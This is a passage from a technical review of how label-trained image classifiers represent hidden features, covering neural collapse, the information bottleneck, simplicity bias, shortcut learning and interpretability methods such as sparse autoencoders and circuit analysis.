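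Zhou and Klindt also show how a few mixtures can sometimes reveal many latent variables. Suppose that only one of three variables is nonzero in any picture, and the network encodes z₁ + z₃ and z₂ + z₃. If both sums equal 3, z₃ must be 3. A search for the explanation with the fewest nonzero variables can find this answer, but a linear probe cannot. In simulations, a search without access to the true variables recovered them with an average correlation of about 0.86 when one was nonzero at a time, and did worse when more were.

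The theorem assumes perfect training, enough units, and log-odds that are weighted sums of the latent variables. It also assumes that the picture determines all its latent variables, which is false if a tree hides half the cow, and that the loss is an average over an unlimited supply of pictures rather than a finite training set.

If a network has too few units, its best representation is generally no longer a weighted sum and distorts the latent variables. Zhou and Klindt tested this with labels that depended on eight mixtures. With two, four or six units, a network that was not restricted to weighted sums reached a lower loss than one that was. With eight or ten units, both came close to zero mismatch. ResNet-50 has more than enough final units for ImageNet, so the assumption of enough units is probably not the main problem for ordinary classifiers.

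The assumption of unlimited data matters more. A training set usually contains each photograph once, with one label. A network can keep lowering its loss on a photograph of a cow by raising the probability it assigns to "cow" towards 1, without learning that some cows look more like horses than others do.

### Neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied what happens when training continues after a network already gets almost every training label right. They trained three types of convolutional network on seven image collections, including MNIST and ImageNet, for 300 or 350 passes through the data. Four changes took place together, which they named neural collapse:

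1. The representations of all training images in a class moved towards the class average, until the differences within a class were tiny compared with the differences between classes.
2. The class averages moved to equal distances from the overall average, with equal angles between them and as far apart as possible. With three classes, they form an equilateral triangle. With 1,000 classes, the angles are very close to 90 degrees.
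3. The readout weights for each class lined up with that class's average.
4. The network's answer became the class whose average was closest to the image's representation.

If collapse were complete, a brown cow and a white cow in the training set would have the same final representation. The cow average would also be as far from the horse average as from the freight-car average, so the representation would no longer reflect that cows are more like horses than like freight cars.

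The cross-entropy gradient helps explain this. Each training step pushes an image's representation in a direction that depends only on the readout weights, the correct label and the predicted probabilities. Two cow images with the same predicted probabilities therefore get the same push, even if they look very different. As these shared pushes add up, the original differences between the images become relatively small.

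*Diagonalizing the Softmax* (Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis, 2025) proves that, in a simplified model, gradient descent in very small steps leads to the collapsed arrangement of class averages and readout weights. The model lets each training image's representation move freely, as if the earlier layers could produce any representation. The proof also assumes a special starting arrangement of weights and a number of classes that is a power of two. Progress can be extremely slow, and with eight or more classes the model can initially move away from collapse. The model contains no pixels, so no cue is harder to learn than another. The proof shows which representations the loss pushes toward, but a real network may not be able to produce them.

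Collapse may also leave room for information beyond the label. Papyan and colleagues' measure of variation within a class counts only the directions in which the class averages differ, of which there are at most C − 1. Once the readout has lined up with the averages, the remainder ν lies outside these directions, so it could vary with a cow's colour without affecting the measure. Weight decay, a common addition to training that slightly shrinks every weight at each step, works against this because the loss does not restore weights that only encode colour.

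Collapse on training images also doesn't guarantee collapse on new ones. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, collapsed on the training images but not on the test images. In several settings, stronger collapse in training was associated with worse results on test images or new tasks. Papyan and colleagues had found that training past zero error raised test accuracy by a median of 0.35 percentage points. But two of their three ImageNet networks lost accuracy over the same period, one falling from 65.0 to 62.4 per cent.

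### The information bottleneck dispute

An older theory, called the information bottleneck, predicts a more drastic loss of detail. According to the review *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023), Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby proposed in 2017 that training has two phases. During a short fitting phase, the representation gains information about both the picture and the label. During a much longer compression phase, it discards information about the picture that is not needed for the label. The theory treats training as minimizing I(X;T) − βI(T;Y), where I(X;T) is the number of bits the representation T carries about the picture X, I(T;Y) is the number it carries about the label Y, and β sets the balance between them.

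If 1,024 equally common pictures all have different representations, the representation carries 10 bits about which picture it came from. If the pictures fall into two equal classes and the representation keeps only the class, it carries one bit. According to this theory, losing the other nine bits helps the network classify new pictures, because it can no longer rely on accidental details.

*A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) summarizes one objection, which came from an experiment by Andrew Saxe and colleagues. Compression appeared in networks whose units squeeze their output between −1 and 1, but not in networks whose units replace negative values with zero, as in most modern image classifiers. The networks without compression still classified new pictures well. Compression can also appear when every training step uses the whole training set, according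 to *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026), so the randomness of training on small batches can't be its only cause.

A more basic objection is that a measured fall in I(X;T) may not reflect a loss of information. A standard network always gives the same picture the same representation, and it usually gives two different pictures at least slightly different ones. In principle, the representation therefore still identifies the picture, and I(X;T) stays constant or is infinite. Researchers got lower values by sorting activations into bins and treating all the values in a bin as equal. When training moves pictures of a class close together, more of them share a bin and the estimate falls. According to the lecture notes, Ziv Goldfeld and colleagues found that such estimates can track this clustering instead of a true loss of information.

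Cao, Khan and Cheng (2023) still defend the theory in *Justices for Information Bottleneck Theory*, arguing that adding an auxiliary function to the analysis can account for the networks in which compression did not appear. *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) avoids the measurement problem by studying networks whose units take only two values, which makes the information finite. It concludes that compression does not necessarily indicate better performance on new data. Measurement remains difficult for large classifiers. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) notes that one estimator designed for convolutional networks did not scale to networks as wide as ResNet.

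The geometric part of the claim has held up better than the idea that networks delete information. *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (2025) connects the two theories by proving that variation within classes limits how much superfluous information a representation can hold. This suggests that compression is a consequence of neural collapse. If so, differences in cows' colour may remain in the final representation but be too small to read easily.

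### How an easy cue can crowd out a hard one

Collapse mainly concerns what happens after a network gets the training labels right, but the network may already have learned a narrow rule by then. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, using data in which either of two cues predicted the label perfectly. They measured a cue's difficulty by how many straight pieces the boundary between the classes needs. The boundary needs one piece if all the positive examples lie on one side of a point, and four if positive and negative examples alternate in five bands.

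In one experiment, every image had a handwritten digit above a small photograph. A zero always appeared with a car and a one with a truck. Four types of network learned to classify these images perfectly. When the researchers swapped the photographs at random, accuracy barely changed, but when they swapped the digits, it fell to chance. The photographs could have been used too, since a network trained on them alone reached 95.4 per cent accuracy. On the researchers' artificial data, a network used a single easy cue and none of the 249 hard ones.

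Shah and colleagues also proved a version of this for a network with one hidden layer. After a few training steps, its weights on an easy cue are roughly √d times as large as those on a hard cue, where d is the number of inputs. The theorem assumes very simple data and a loss other than cross-entropy. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note that earlier demonstrations used partly artificial data because researchers had no general definition of a feature. They define one rigorously, but only for networks with one hidden layer.

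One explanation is gradient starvation. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term for cases in which frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. This resembles Kamin's result with rats, because once a network can get the right answer from an easy cue, little gradient remains for learning another.

Suppose a linear classifier tells cows from horses by two cues. Grass is the stronger cue, with the value 3 for cows and −3 for horses. The animal's outline is the weaker one, with the values 1 and −1. With weights a on grass and b on outline, the log-odds of the correct answer are 3a + b on every training picture. Both weights start at zero. Each training step raises b in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability of the correct answer, and raises a by three times as much. So a is always 3b, and the log-odds are 10b. If training stops when the log-odds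 reach 5, b is 0.5 and a is 1.5.

| | Trained on outline alone | Trained on both cues |
|---|---|---|
| Final weight on grass | none | 1.5 |
| Final weight on outline | 5 | 0.5 |
| Probability of the correct answer in training | 0.993 | 0.993 |
| Probability when the grass misleads | 0.993 | 0.018 |

With grass present, the outline's final weight is a tenth of what it would be otherwise. The gradient on that weight has fallen from 0.5 at the start to 0.0067, about 75 times smaller, so further training would increase the weight very little. For it to reach 5, the log-odds would have to reach 50, and by then the gradient would be practically zero.

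Exceptions could change this. If a single cow without grass entered the training set at this point, it would change the weights as much as about 147 ordinary pictures. But a large network may memorize the exceptions. In another of Shah and colleagues' experiments, the easy cue could predict only 95 per cent of the labels, while each hard cue could predict all of them. The networks still ignored the hard cues. They got at least 98 per cent of the training examples right but only about 95 per cent of the test examples, so they had apparently memorized many of the exceptions.

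In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) proved that strengthening one cue can reduce the trained network's response to another. The proof covers two classes, two interacting cues and very wide networks trained with cross-entropy and weight decay. They proposed replacing weight decay with a penalty on large output scores, so that training does less to keep raising the network's confidence in the stronger cue.

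They tested the penalty on photographs of celebrities that a network had to sort into blond and dark-haired. Blond men made up only 0.85 per cent of the training set. With ordinary training, average accuracy was 94.6 per cent, but accuracy on the group where the network did worst was only 40.4 per cent. With the penalty, worst-group accuracy rose to 83.2 per cent and average accuracy fell to 91.6 per cent. The method needed separate settings for each class, so its success may depend on careful tuning. Still, the large gain in worst-group accuracy suggests that ordinary training had left useful information in the pictures unused.

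Pezeshki and colleagues point out that starvation can also help, because ignoring weaker cues may protect the network from learning accidental patterns if the easy cue remains reliable. Their tests, like those of Shah and colleagues, measure how much the network's output depends on a cue. A cue that has no effect on the output might still be readable from the representation, and researchers have tested this separately by retraining the last layer.

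### Shortcuts as the patterns a network learns fastest

*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) gives a more general account of why networks rely on some cues over others. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) measures how much a training step on one picture changes the network's output for another. If a step on a picture of a cow in a meadow raises the cow score for every other picture with grass, the kernel has large values between the cow picture and each of those pictures.

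Mathematicians can break the kernel down into eigenfunctions, which are patterns of outputs across all the pictures. The network learns each pattern at a speed set by its eigenvalue. For a very wide network trained on squared error, the error remaining in a pattern is proportional to e^(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate, λ is the eigenvalue and t is the training time. If one pattern has an eigenvalue of 10 and another has an eigenvalue of 1, the second still has 74 per cent of its error left when the first has only 5 per cent. If "grass or no grass" matches the first pattern and something subtler, such as the animal's outline, matches the second, the network learns the grass long before the outline.

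Lim and colleagues calculated the eigenvalues for a linear network whose training pictures form clusters, such as cows on grass and cows on sand. When the cluster centres are at right angles, the eigenvalue for a cluster is v + qr², where q is the cluster's share of the data, r is the distance of its centre from zero, and v is the average spread within clusters. The cluster's weight in the linear classifier that minimises squared error has magnitude qr/(v + qr²). The table compares a cluster containing 45 per cent of the pictures with one containing 5 per cent, with r set to 1.

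| Spread within clusters (v) | Eigenvalues | Final weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.46 and 0.06 | 0.98 and 0.83 |
| 1 | 1.45 and 1.05 | 0.31 and 0.05 |

When the clusters are tight, the network learns the common one much faster but eventually gives both similar weight. When they are spread out, the network learns both at similar speeds but eventually gives the common cluster over six times as much weight. The usual cue can therefore stay dominant however long training lasts. Lim and colleagues also prove that, in a linear network, a very strong penalty on large scores leads to the same boundary as squared error. That boundary still favours the common clusters, so Pezeshki and colleagues' remedy can't remove every cause of shortcuts.

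In experiments with ResNet-18 (a smaller relative of ResNet-50) on photographs of birds and celebrities, shortcut labels matched the leading eigenfunctions better than the true labels did. This supports the researchers' explanation, but they chose the shortcut labels by examining the trained network's predictions, so the result doesn't show that they could have used the kernel to find the shortcuts in advance.

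### Why the two sets of results are compatible

The recovery theorems describe a network at the lowest possible loss over an unlimited supply of pictures. Simplicity bias and gradient starvation concern the path gradient descent takes on a finite training set. A network can come very close to the lowest loss while its representation remains far from the one in the theorems. In the example with grass and outline, a cow without grass has a loss of about 4. If one picture in 1,000 is like this, these exceptions add only 0.004 to the average loss, less than the 0.0067 that remains on ordinary pictures.

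If grass and cows always appear together, Zhou and Klindt's theorem doesn't apply, because its proof requires the latent variables to vary in every direction.

Lim and colleagues found that even the best possible linear classifier is biased towards common clusters, so the training process is not the only source of this bias. A linear network trained on squared error usually can't match the true label probabilities for every picture, and the fit with the lowest average error favours the common cases. The recovery theorems assume a network flexible enough to match those probabilities.

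Neural collapse is also compatible with the recovery theorems, because the theorems allow ν to be zero. Under the theorems, ν depends on influences other than the labels, such as the architecture, the starting weights and weight decay. These influences don't always remove information the labels don't require. Reizinger and colleagues trained a network on Shapes 3D only to name an object's category, and a probe could still read the object's size from it almost perfectly.

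## What inspection of trained classifiers has found

If a probe can read an object's size from the activity of a network trained only to name the object's category, that activity must contain information about size. But the probe's success doesn't show which units carry the information or whether any later calculation depends on it. Researchers have several tools for inspecting trained networks, but only some can show that a network uses information as well as containing it.

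### From probes to single units

Linear probes provide the weakest evidence, because the network may never use the information they detect. For example, the cow detector with the score 3g − 2 doesn't use the animal's outline, yet a probe can recover the outline perfectly from the detector.

The probe itself also learns. ResNet-50's final representation has 2,048 numbers per image, and a linear probe on it can usually fit any two-way labelling of up to 2,049 images, even a random one. An experimenter therefore needs to measure the probe's accuracy on new images and compare it with that of a probe on raw pixels or on an untrained network.

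The images that activate a unit most strongly give a more concrete idea of what it does. An experimenter can sort a large collection of photographs by the unit's activity and inspect the top few. Another method is to start from random pixels and repeatedly adjust them to increase the activity, which produces a synthetic image called a feature visualization. Both methods show only extremes, and a unit whose top nine images show dog snouts may also respond moderately to many other things.

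Visualizations can also mislead. Robert Geirhos and colleagues later deliberately altered networks so that they behaved normally on photographs but produced arbitrary, unrelated pictures when anyone tried to visualize their units. They also found that even in an ordinary classifier, synthetic and natural images activate largely different units through much of the network. Visualizations are therefore a good source of guesses, which need to be checked on real photographs.

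Network Dissection, which David Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, measures how well a unit matches a concept instead of relying on the experimenter's impression. It uses images in which people have marked the pixels belonging to each concept, and compares those pixels with the region where the unit is most active. Suppose the unit's region covers 40 pixels, a lamp covers 50, and they share 30. Together they cover 60, so the overlap is 30/60, or 0.5. If the average overlap for a concept passes a threshold, the unit counts as a detector for it.

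The best-known result came from networks trained only to name scenes, such as bedrooms and streets. Some of their units responded to particular objects, such as lamps or cars. This is good evidence that training on labels can produce features for things the labels don't name, presumably because objects help to identify scenes. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) point out in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* that the method used to identify these units can find only concepts on a preset list and examines units one at a time.

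An experimenter can test whether a network uses a unit by holding the unit's activity at zero or at its usual value and seeing what changes. When Bau and colleagues switched off a small set of units important to one type of scene in a scene classifier, accuracy on that type fell sharply but overall accuracy barely changed. A large effect like this shows that the network uses the units, but a small effect is harder to interpret because other units may carry the same information.

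### Tracing features through the weights

In their Circuits project, published from 2020, Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues studied InceptionV1 (also known as GoogLeNet), a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. They tried to work out the network's calculations from its weights. Some of its early units respond to curves, each most strongly at a particular orientation. The researchers confirmed this by rotating curves and plotting each unit's activity against the angle.

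They also traced how the network detects a dog's head. At first, separate units detect heads facing left and heads facing right. Evidence for a head facing one way excites the units for that direction and inhibits the units for the other. Later units receive positive weights from both, so they respond to a head facing either way. The network has assembled parts into a whole and then discarded the direction, which doesn't matter for the label. This circuit shows that label training can produce much more than a link between a texture and a word. But the researchers picked it out of a network with thousands of units, so it doesn't show what label training usually produces.

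Many other units are harder to describe. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, mention an InceptionV1 unit that responds both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. Researchers call units with several unrelated meanings polysemantic. The essay *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites a 2013 finding by Christian Szegedy and colleagues that individual units in vision networks seemed no easier to interpret than random weighted combinations of units.

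One explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction. Suppose a layer has two units, whose activities can be negative, and three features with these directions:

- grass: (1, 0)
- horns: (−0.5, 0.87)
- wheels: (−0.5, −0.87)

The first unit changes whenever any of the three features is present, so its activity looks meaningless by itself. But if only one feature is present, it can be recovered exactly by taking the dot product of the layer's activity with each feature's direction and replacing negative results with zero. A picture with only horns gives 0 for grass, 1 for horns and 0 for wheels. If grass and horns appear together, the activity is (0.5, 0.87) and the results are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which identifies the right features at half their true strength. The scheme works best when few features are active at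 once.

In *DUNE*, Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026) assume that if a unit responds to dogs, violins and oceans, different units in the previous layer drive it each time. For the images that excite the unit most, their method multiplies each incoming activity by its weight, groups images with similar patterns of contributions, and splits the unit into one sub-unit per group. If the original unit computes 2d + 3v, where d comes from a dog unit and v from a violin unit, the sub-units compute 2d and 3v. These add up to the original value, so the network behaves exactly as before. They report that, across several models, the sub-units have more consistent meanings than the original units. This suggests that a unit with mixed responses can be combining signals that were separate in the previous layer, and that the network needn't have confused dogs with violins.

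### Sparse autoencoders

The most widely used tool for undoing superposition is the sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that describes a layer's activity as a sum of a few features from a long list. A common version computes

z = TopK(W(x − b)), x̂ = Dz + b

where x is the layer's activity and z is the list of feature activities. TopK keeps the K largest entries and sets the rest to zero. W and D are tables of adjustable weights, b is an adjustable offset, and each column of D is one feature's direction. Training adjusts them so that the reconstruction x̂ matches x as closely as possible, without using any labels. The search for a sparse explanation resembles the one that Zhou and Klindt used to recover many latent variables from a few mixtures.

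Most recent studies examine vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches and keep a list of numbers for each patch. Every layer adds to these lists, partly by moving information between patches. In ViT-B, a standard vision transformer, each list has 768 numbers. Colin and colleagues described each list with 7,680 possible features, at most 38 of which could be active at once.

The method has filled gaps in older work on InceptionV1. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, found curve features for orientations that no known single unit covered, and split some polysemantic units into simpler parts. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) examined the network's parallel branches, some of which process one position at a time while others process a five-by-five neighbourhood. In one layer, colour features drew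 largely on the single-position branch. For animal parts, the five-by-five branch supplied roughly 40 to 60 per cent of the representation. This division makes sense because recognizing an animal part requires a wider area of the image than judging colour does.

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), the broadest survey, annotated about 6,600 features by hand, 200 from every layer of a label-trained transformer, CLIP, and DINOv2, which was trained on images without labels. In blind ratings, both the researchers and 16 non-experts found the features in every layer easier to interpret than single units. Early layers of the label-trained transformer mostly had features for colours, lines and other local patterns, and later layers had features for object parts and whole objects. The transformer's curve features together covered every angle, and its position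 features together covered the whole image.

The results are uneven. One feature, in the sixth layer, responded to the foreheads of many different animals despite large differences in appearance. Another, in the first layer, detected L-shaped corners but failed when a corner straddled two patches instead of fitting inside one. Features in the middle layers were the hardest to interpret, and included one for the narrow space between two objects.

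### Are label-trained features easier for people to understand?

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel showed people images that activated a unit strongly or weakly, then asked which of two new images would activate it more. They compared nine vision models and found none easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old.

Colin and colleagues found a flaw in this kind of test. They replaced the example images that most excited a unit with images from the middle of the ranking, which reveal little about it. People should then have scored 50 per cent, but they scored 60.0 per cent for ResNet-50 and 53.6 per cent for a transformer, apparently by working out what the unit did not respond to. In the original test, ResNet-50 had looked easier to interpret, with a score of 83 per cent against the transformer's 80, but the transformer looked easier when the scores were compared with these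 baselines.

The researchers ran their own test, in which participants saw examples of a sparse-autoencoder feature and then either clicked where it would appear in a new image or described it in words. Participants also rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers compared two label-trained transformers with DINOv2, its successor DINOv3, CLIP, and SigLIP, another model trained on images and text. They analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people. A location score of 50 is chance level, and the agreement score measures how similar different people's descriptions were.

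| Model | Training | Location score | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | labels | 86 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S (smaller) | labels | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | images and text | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | images only | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | images and text | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | images only | 71 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

The label-trained ViT-B ranked first on both accuracy measures and DINOv2 ranked last. People nevertheless felt most confident about DINOv2's features, so a researcher's sense of having understood a feature is poor evidence that they have understood it.

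The table compares how easy the networks are to interpret, not how rich their features are. A network with a few crude features could be very easy to understand, and in this study ease of interpretation did not track performance on other tasks. The researchers also chose the features that contributed most to predicting ImageNet classes, which may favour a network trained on those classes. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that label training produces mostly meaningless fragments, because people could locate and describe the features that mattered most for the labels better in a label-trained network than in models with much richer training signals.

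### From features to whole decisions

A feature that people can name may still have no effect on the classifier's output. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) treats features as hypotheses to test by intervening in the network. *SALVE* (2025) found features in a ResNet-18 classifier by averaging each feature's activity over the images of a class, then used them to guide changes to the network's weights.

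The survey of 6,600 features also tested whether small groups of features could account for a transformer's decisions. The researchers worked backwards from a class score, selecting the most influential features in each layer. They then measured how much of the score this circuit could reproduce when the other features stayed at their typical values:

faithfulness = (circuit's score − empty circuit's score) / (full model's score − empty circuit's score)

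If the full model scores 10, the empty circuit 2 and the selected circuit 9, faithfulness is (9 − 2)/(10 − 2), or 87.5 per cent. On 1,500 ImageNet images, average faithfulness across circuits of different sizes in the label-trained transformer was 94.1 per cent with features and 61.4 per cent with single units. Random feature circuits reached 30.2 per cent. Feature circuits reached 85.1 per cent in DINOv2 and 82.3 per cent in CLIP.

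Much of the success came from the method of finding circuits. A simpler selection method gave only 64.9 per cent in the label-trained network, and the rest came from choosing connections better and correcting for noisy gradients. So when a circuit search fails, the search method may be at fault. When the researchers switched off circuit features in one layer, activity in the circuit's later features fell by about 55 per cent, compared with 36 per cent for random circuits. The selected features influence one another, but the circuit doesn't account for everything that drives them.

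*Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) looked at connections instead of features and extracted a separate circuit for each ImageNet class. In ViT-B, the circuits kept almost all of the classification accuracy with fewer than 10 per cent of the connections. They were about a tenth the size of equally accurate circuits from the best earlier method.

These results show that a limited part of the network accounts for most of its performance on any one class. They don't show whether that part responds to the animal or its surroundings, because a network that identifies cows by the grass around them could also have a very small and very faithful circuit. Finding out which cue a circuit relies on still requires identifying its features and testing them on images in which the cues conflict.

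### How far to trust the features

A sparse autoencoder only approximates the layer it describes. In the survey of transformers, the researchers accepted autoencoders that left up to 15 per cent of the variation unexplained, and the unexplained part could be important to how the network works. People who look for features that can be switched on and off may also find them where the network is structured differently.

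In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) tested the measures researchers use to judge such features. They had a language model write a description of each feature from captions of the image patches that activated it. A language model then used the description to predict the feature's activity on other patches, and the feature's score was the correlation between its predicted and true activity. They checked the approach in a user survey. The scores did not correlate with standard measures such as sparsity or reconstruction quality, nor did those measures correlate with each other. A claim that an autoencoder has found "interpretable" features therefore means little unless the researcher says how they measured interpretability.

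In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) re-examined InceptionV1 with a method that groups directions into blocks, so that one feature can have several dimensions. They found that the model's curve detectors all read from a single continuous structure, or manifold, that represents curves of every orientation.

A simplified version shows how this can work. Let two numbers, cos θ and sin θ, represent a curve at angle θ. A unit that prefers the angle φ can compute cos φ cos θ + sin φ sin θ, which equals cos(θ − φ), and replace negative values with zero. For a curve at 30 degrees, a unit that prefers 0 degrees has an activity of 0.87, and one that prefers 90 degrees has an activity of 0.5. Ten such units look like ten separate detectors, but all of them read the same two numbers. (Fel and colleagues found further components, so the real structure is more complicated.)

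An ordinary sparse autoencoder has trouble with structures like this because it assigns each feature a single direction. Fel and colleagues showed this on artificial data made by adding together known shapes, such as circles and spheres. Their block methods recovered 93 to 97 per cent of the variation in each shape, while a standard sparse autoencoder recovered about 53 per cent and broke the shapes into pieces. When a sparse autoencoder finds a concept in pieces, the fragmentation may therefore come from the autoencoder rather than the network.

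### The fractured entangled representation hypothesis

Kumar, Clune and colleagues hypothesize that training a network towards a fixed target tends to produce representations that are both fractured and entangled. In a fractured representation, the network handles one concept with several disconnected mechanisms, each for a different context. A representation is entangled when mechanisms for unrelated things interfere with each other. They contrast this with a unified, factored representation, in which each concept has one mechanism and unrelated concepts are kept separate.

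Three networks could draw exactly the same face but represent it differently. In the first, one weight sets the size of both eyes, so increasing it enlarges both and the face stays symmetrical. In the second, each eye has its own weight, so the representation of eye size is fractured, and changing one weight makes the face lopsided. The third is like the second, except that the left eye's weight also moves the jaw, so the representation is entangled as well as fractured.

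Kumar and colleagues compared two networks that generate the same image of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre and returns that pixel's colour, so running it on every pixel produces the whole image. Plotting a hidden unit's activity at every pixel also produces an image, which shows everything that unit does. Nobody can inspect an image classifier this completely, because there are too many possible photographs to test them all.

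The first skull came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. Visitors, who had no fixed goal, saw 15 images and chose the ones they liked. The program then produced variants by changing the weights of the networks that generated the chosen images and occasionally adding units or connections. For the comparison, the researchers rearranged the skull's evolved network into regular layers, gave a copy random weights, and trained the copy by gradient descent to reproduce the colour of every pixel, which produced a second skull that looks identical to the first.

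The evolved and trained networks look very different inside. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists. Separate units correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth, and the whole network has only 24 distinct patterns. In the trained network, the two sides don't become symmetrical until the output, after 12 layers of irregular patches, many of which look nothing like a skull.

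The researchers then varied one weight at a time. In the evolved network, one weight changed the height of the mouth, and another made the skull wink. Most changes preserved the skull's symmetry. In the trained network, changing a weight distorted the skull in ways that made no sense. The published examples show each network at its best, but the researchers describe them as broadly representative and released the full set.

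Kumar and colleagues tested whether the trained network would look orderly if they examined the right combinations of units, as with superposition. They tried a standard method for finding such combinations and also varied many weights at once in random directions. The trained network still produced disorderly changes, while the evolved one still produced meaningful variations. The second check is stronger because it doesn't depend on any choice of units.

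They suspect that the order in which a network learns things strongly shapes its representation. In the skull's ancestry, symmetry appeared between the 20th and 36th steps, long before anything looked like a skull, and later pictures inherited it. Earlier work by Brian Woolley and Kenneth Stanley supports this. When the same evolutionary program had to reproduce a Picbreeder image as a fixed target, it produced networks with more units and connections than the originals. The fixed target may therefore be more to blame than gradient descent.

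The comparison favours the evolved network in one respect. People tend to like symmetrical pictures and kept breeding pictures whose offspring were interesting, so they indirectly selected for networks that vary in orderly ways. The trained network received only the colours of one finished picture, which don't indicate whether it was made by a symmetrical mechanism or as two separate halves. The experiment shows that networks with identical outputs can have very different representations, but it gives much weaker evidence about how often ordinary training produces bad ones.

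Later work suggests that gradient descent can do better, at least on such pictures. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) repeated the finding with a Picbreeder butterfly and then added a second network to the training. The second network compresses the main network's activity through a very narrow layer and then reconstructs it, and training penalizes the main network for activity that is hard to reconstruct. With this penalty, more units showed the butterfly's symmetry. The improvement did not appear for every random starting point, and the main network reproduced the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately.

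Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, found that gradient descent reached solutions with reusable parts when a network had a suitable depth and the right sparse connections. Outside a narrow range of depth and connectivity, it reached fractured solutions. On this evidence, the architecture can determine which kind of solution a network learns, even when the training method stays the same.

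Thomas (2025), in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II*, gives a theoretical argument, without experiments, that training to reduce average error systematically produces fractured, entangled representations. The argument relies on the fact that one part of a network can scramble its representation and the next part can undo the scrambling, leaving the network's answers and error unchanged. This is true, but it shows only that the error doesn't rule out a disorderly solution, and gradient descent might still tend to find an orderly one.

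### Would it hold for image classifiers?

The skull and butterfly networks each draw a single picture and are not classifiers. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that a network trained on many skulls might learn that skulls are symmetrical. A classifier is trained on over a million photographs, and a single mechanism for ears that works on all of them might be easier to learn than hundreds of separate ones. Convolutional networks also avoid one kind of fracture because they apply the same weights at every position in the image.

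To extend the finding, a researcher could look for units that a classifier needs to recognize cows on grass, switch them off, and test it on cows on grass and cows on sand. If accuracy fell equally on both, the classifier would probably be using one mechanism. If it fell only for cows on grass, the classifier would have separate mechanisms for the same animal. The researcher could test for entanglement by checking whether boats and chairs also became harder to recognize. They would need to repeat the test with sparse-autoencoder features or blocks, in case the choice of units created the result. A second classifier with the same answers but more orderly internal representations would also help. The Picbreeder skull provided such a comparison, but nobody has one for ImageNet.

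None of the follow-up studies ran such a test on an image classifier. In the closest experiment, Sheppard and colleagues trained a small transformer to do division modulo 97 (arithmetic that wraps round after 96). It trained with cross-entropy on half of the 9,312 possible problems, so in effect it sorted them into 97 classes. With ordinary weight decay, it typically fitted the training problems within 1,000 steps but took a median of 98,000 steps to solve the others. The best version of the compression penalty cut this median to 8,000.

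This supports the idea that orderly representations help a network to generalize. But the network without the penalty also generalized in all eight runs, and in an example run its units showed highly regular patterns by the time it did. Cross-entropy training with a fixed target can therefore produce an orderly representation, at least where one exact rule covers every case. In some versions, a compressor with fixed random weights sped up learning by two to three times, so part of the penalty's benefit may come simply from forcing the activity into fewer dimensions.

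Sheppard and colleagues cite a 2026 article by Cammarata, *Neural networks are already clean*, as suggesting that neural representations are easier to understand than people had thought. The curve manifold in InceptionV1 fits that suggestion, because detectors that had looked separate turned out to share one structure. But curves are a simple, early feature, and the hypothesis mainly concerns concepts that appear in many contexts.

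The evidence from the dog-head circuit is more mixed. InceptionV1 detects left-facing and right-facing heads with separate units, much as the trained skull network draws the two halves of its picture separately. Kumar and colleagues would call this separation a fracture. But InceptionV1 joins the two pathways well before the readout, in units that respond to heads facing either direction, whereas the skull's halves match only in the finished picture.

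## Which cues classifiers rely on

Cows and grass nearly always appear together in ordinary photographs, so those photographs can't show whether a circuit for the class "cow" responds to the animal or to the grass. Researchers therefore make pictures that separate such cues.

Two kinds of experiment test which cues a classifier relies on. In a cue-conflict experiment, researchers combine cues from two classes in each picture, such as the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant, and record which class the network predicts. This shows which cue has more influence when the two disagree. In a cue-removal experiment, they weaken or destroy one cue, for example by turning a colour photograph grey, and record how far accuracy falls. This shows how much the network relies on that cue when the remaining ones still point to the right answer.

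The two designs can give opposite impressions of the same network. Suppose a network distinguishes cats from elephants by shape, s, and texture, t. Each variable is 1 if the cue fits a cat, −1 if it fits an elephant, and 0 if it is missing. The network's log-odds of "cat" are 2s + 3t.

| Picture | Log-odds of "cat" | Probability of "cat" |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cat | 5 | 0.99 |
| Cat's shape, elephant's skin | −1 | 0.27 |
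| Cat with its texture removed | 2 | 0.88 |
| Cat with its shape removed | 3 | 0.95 |

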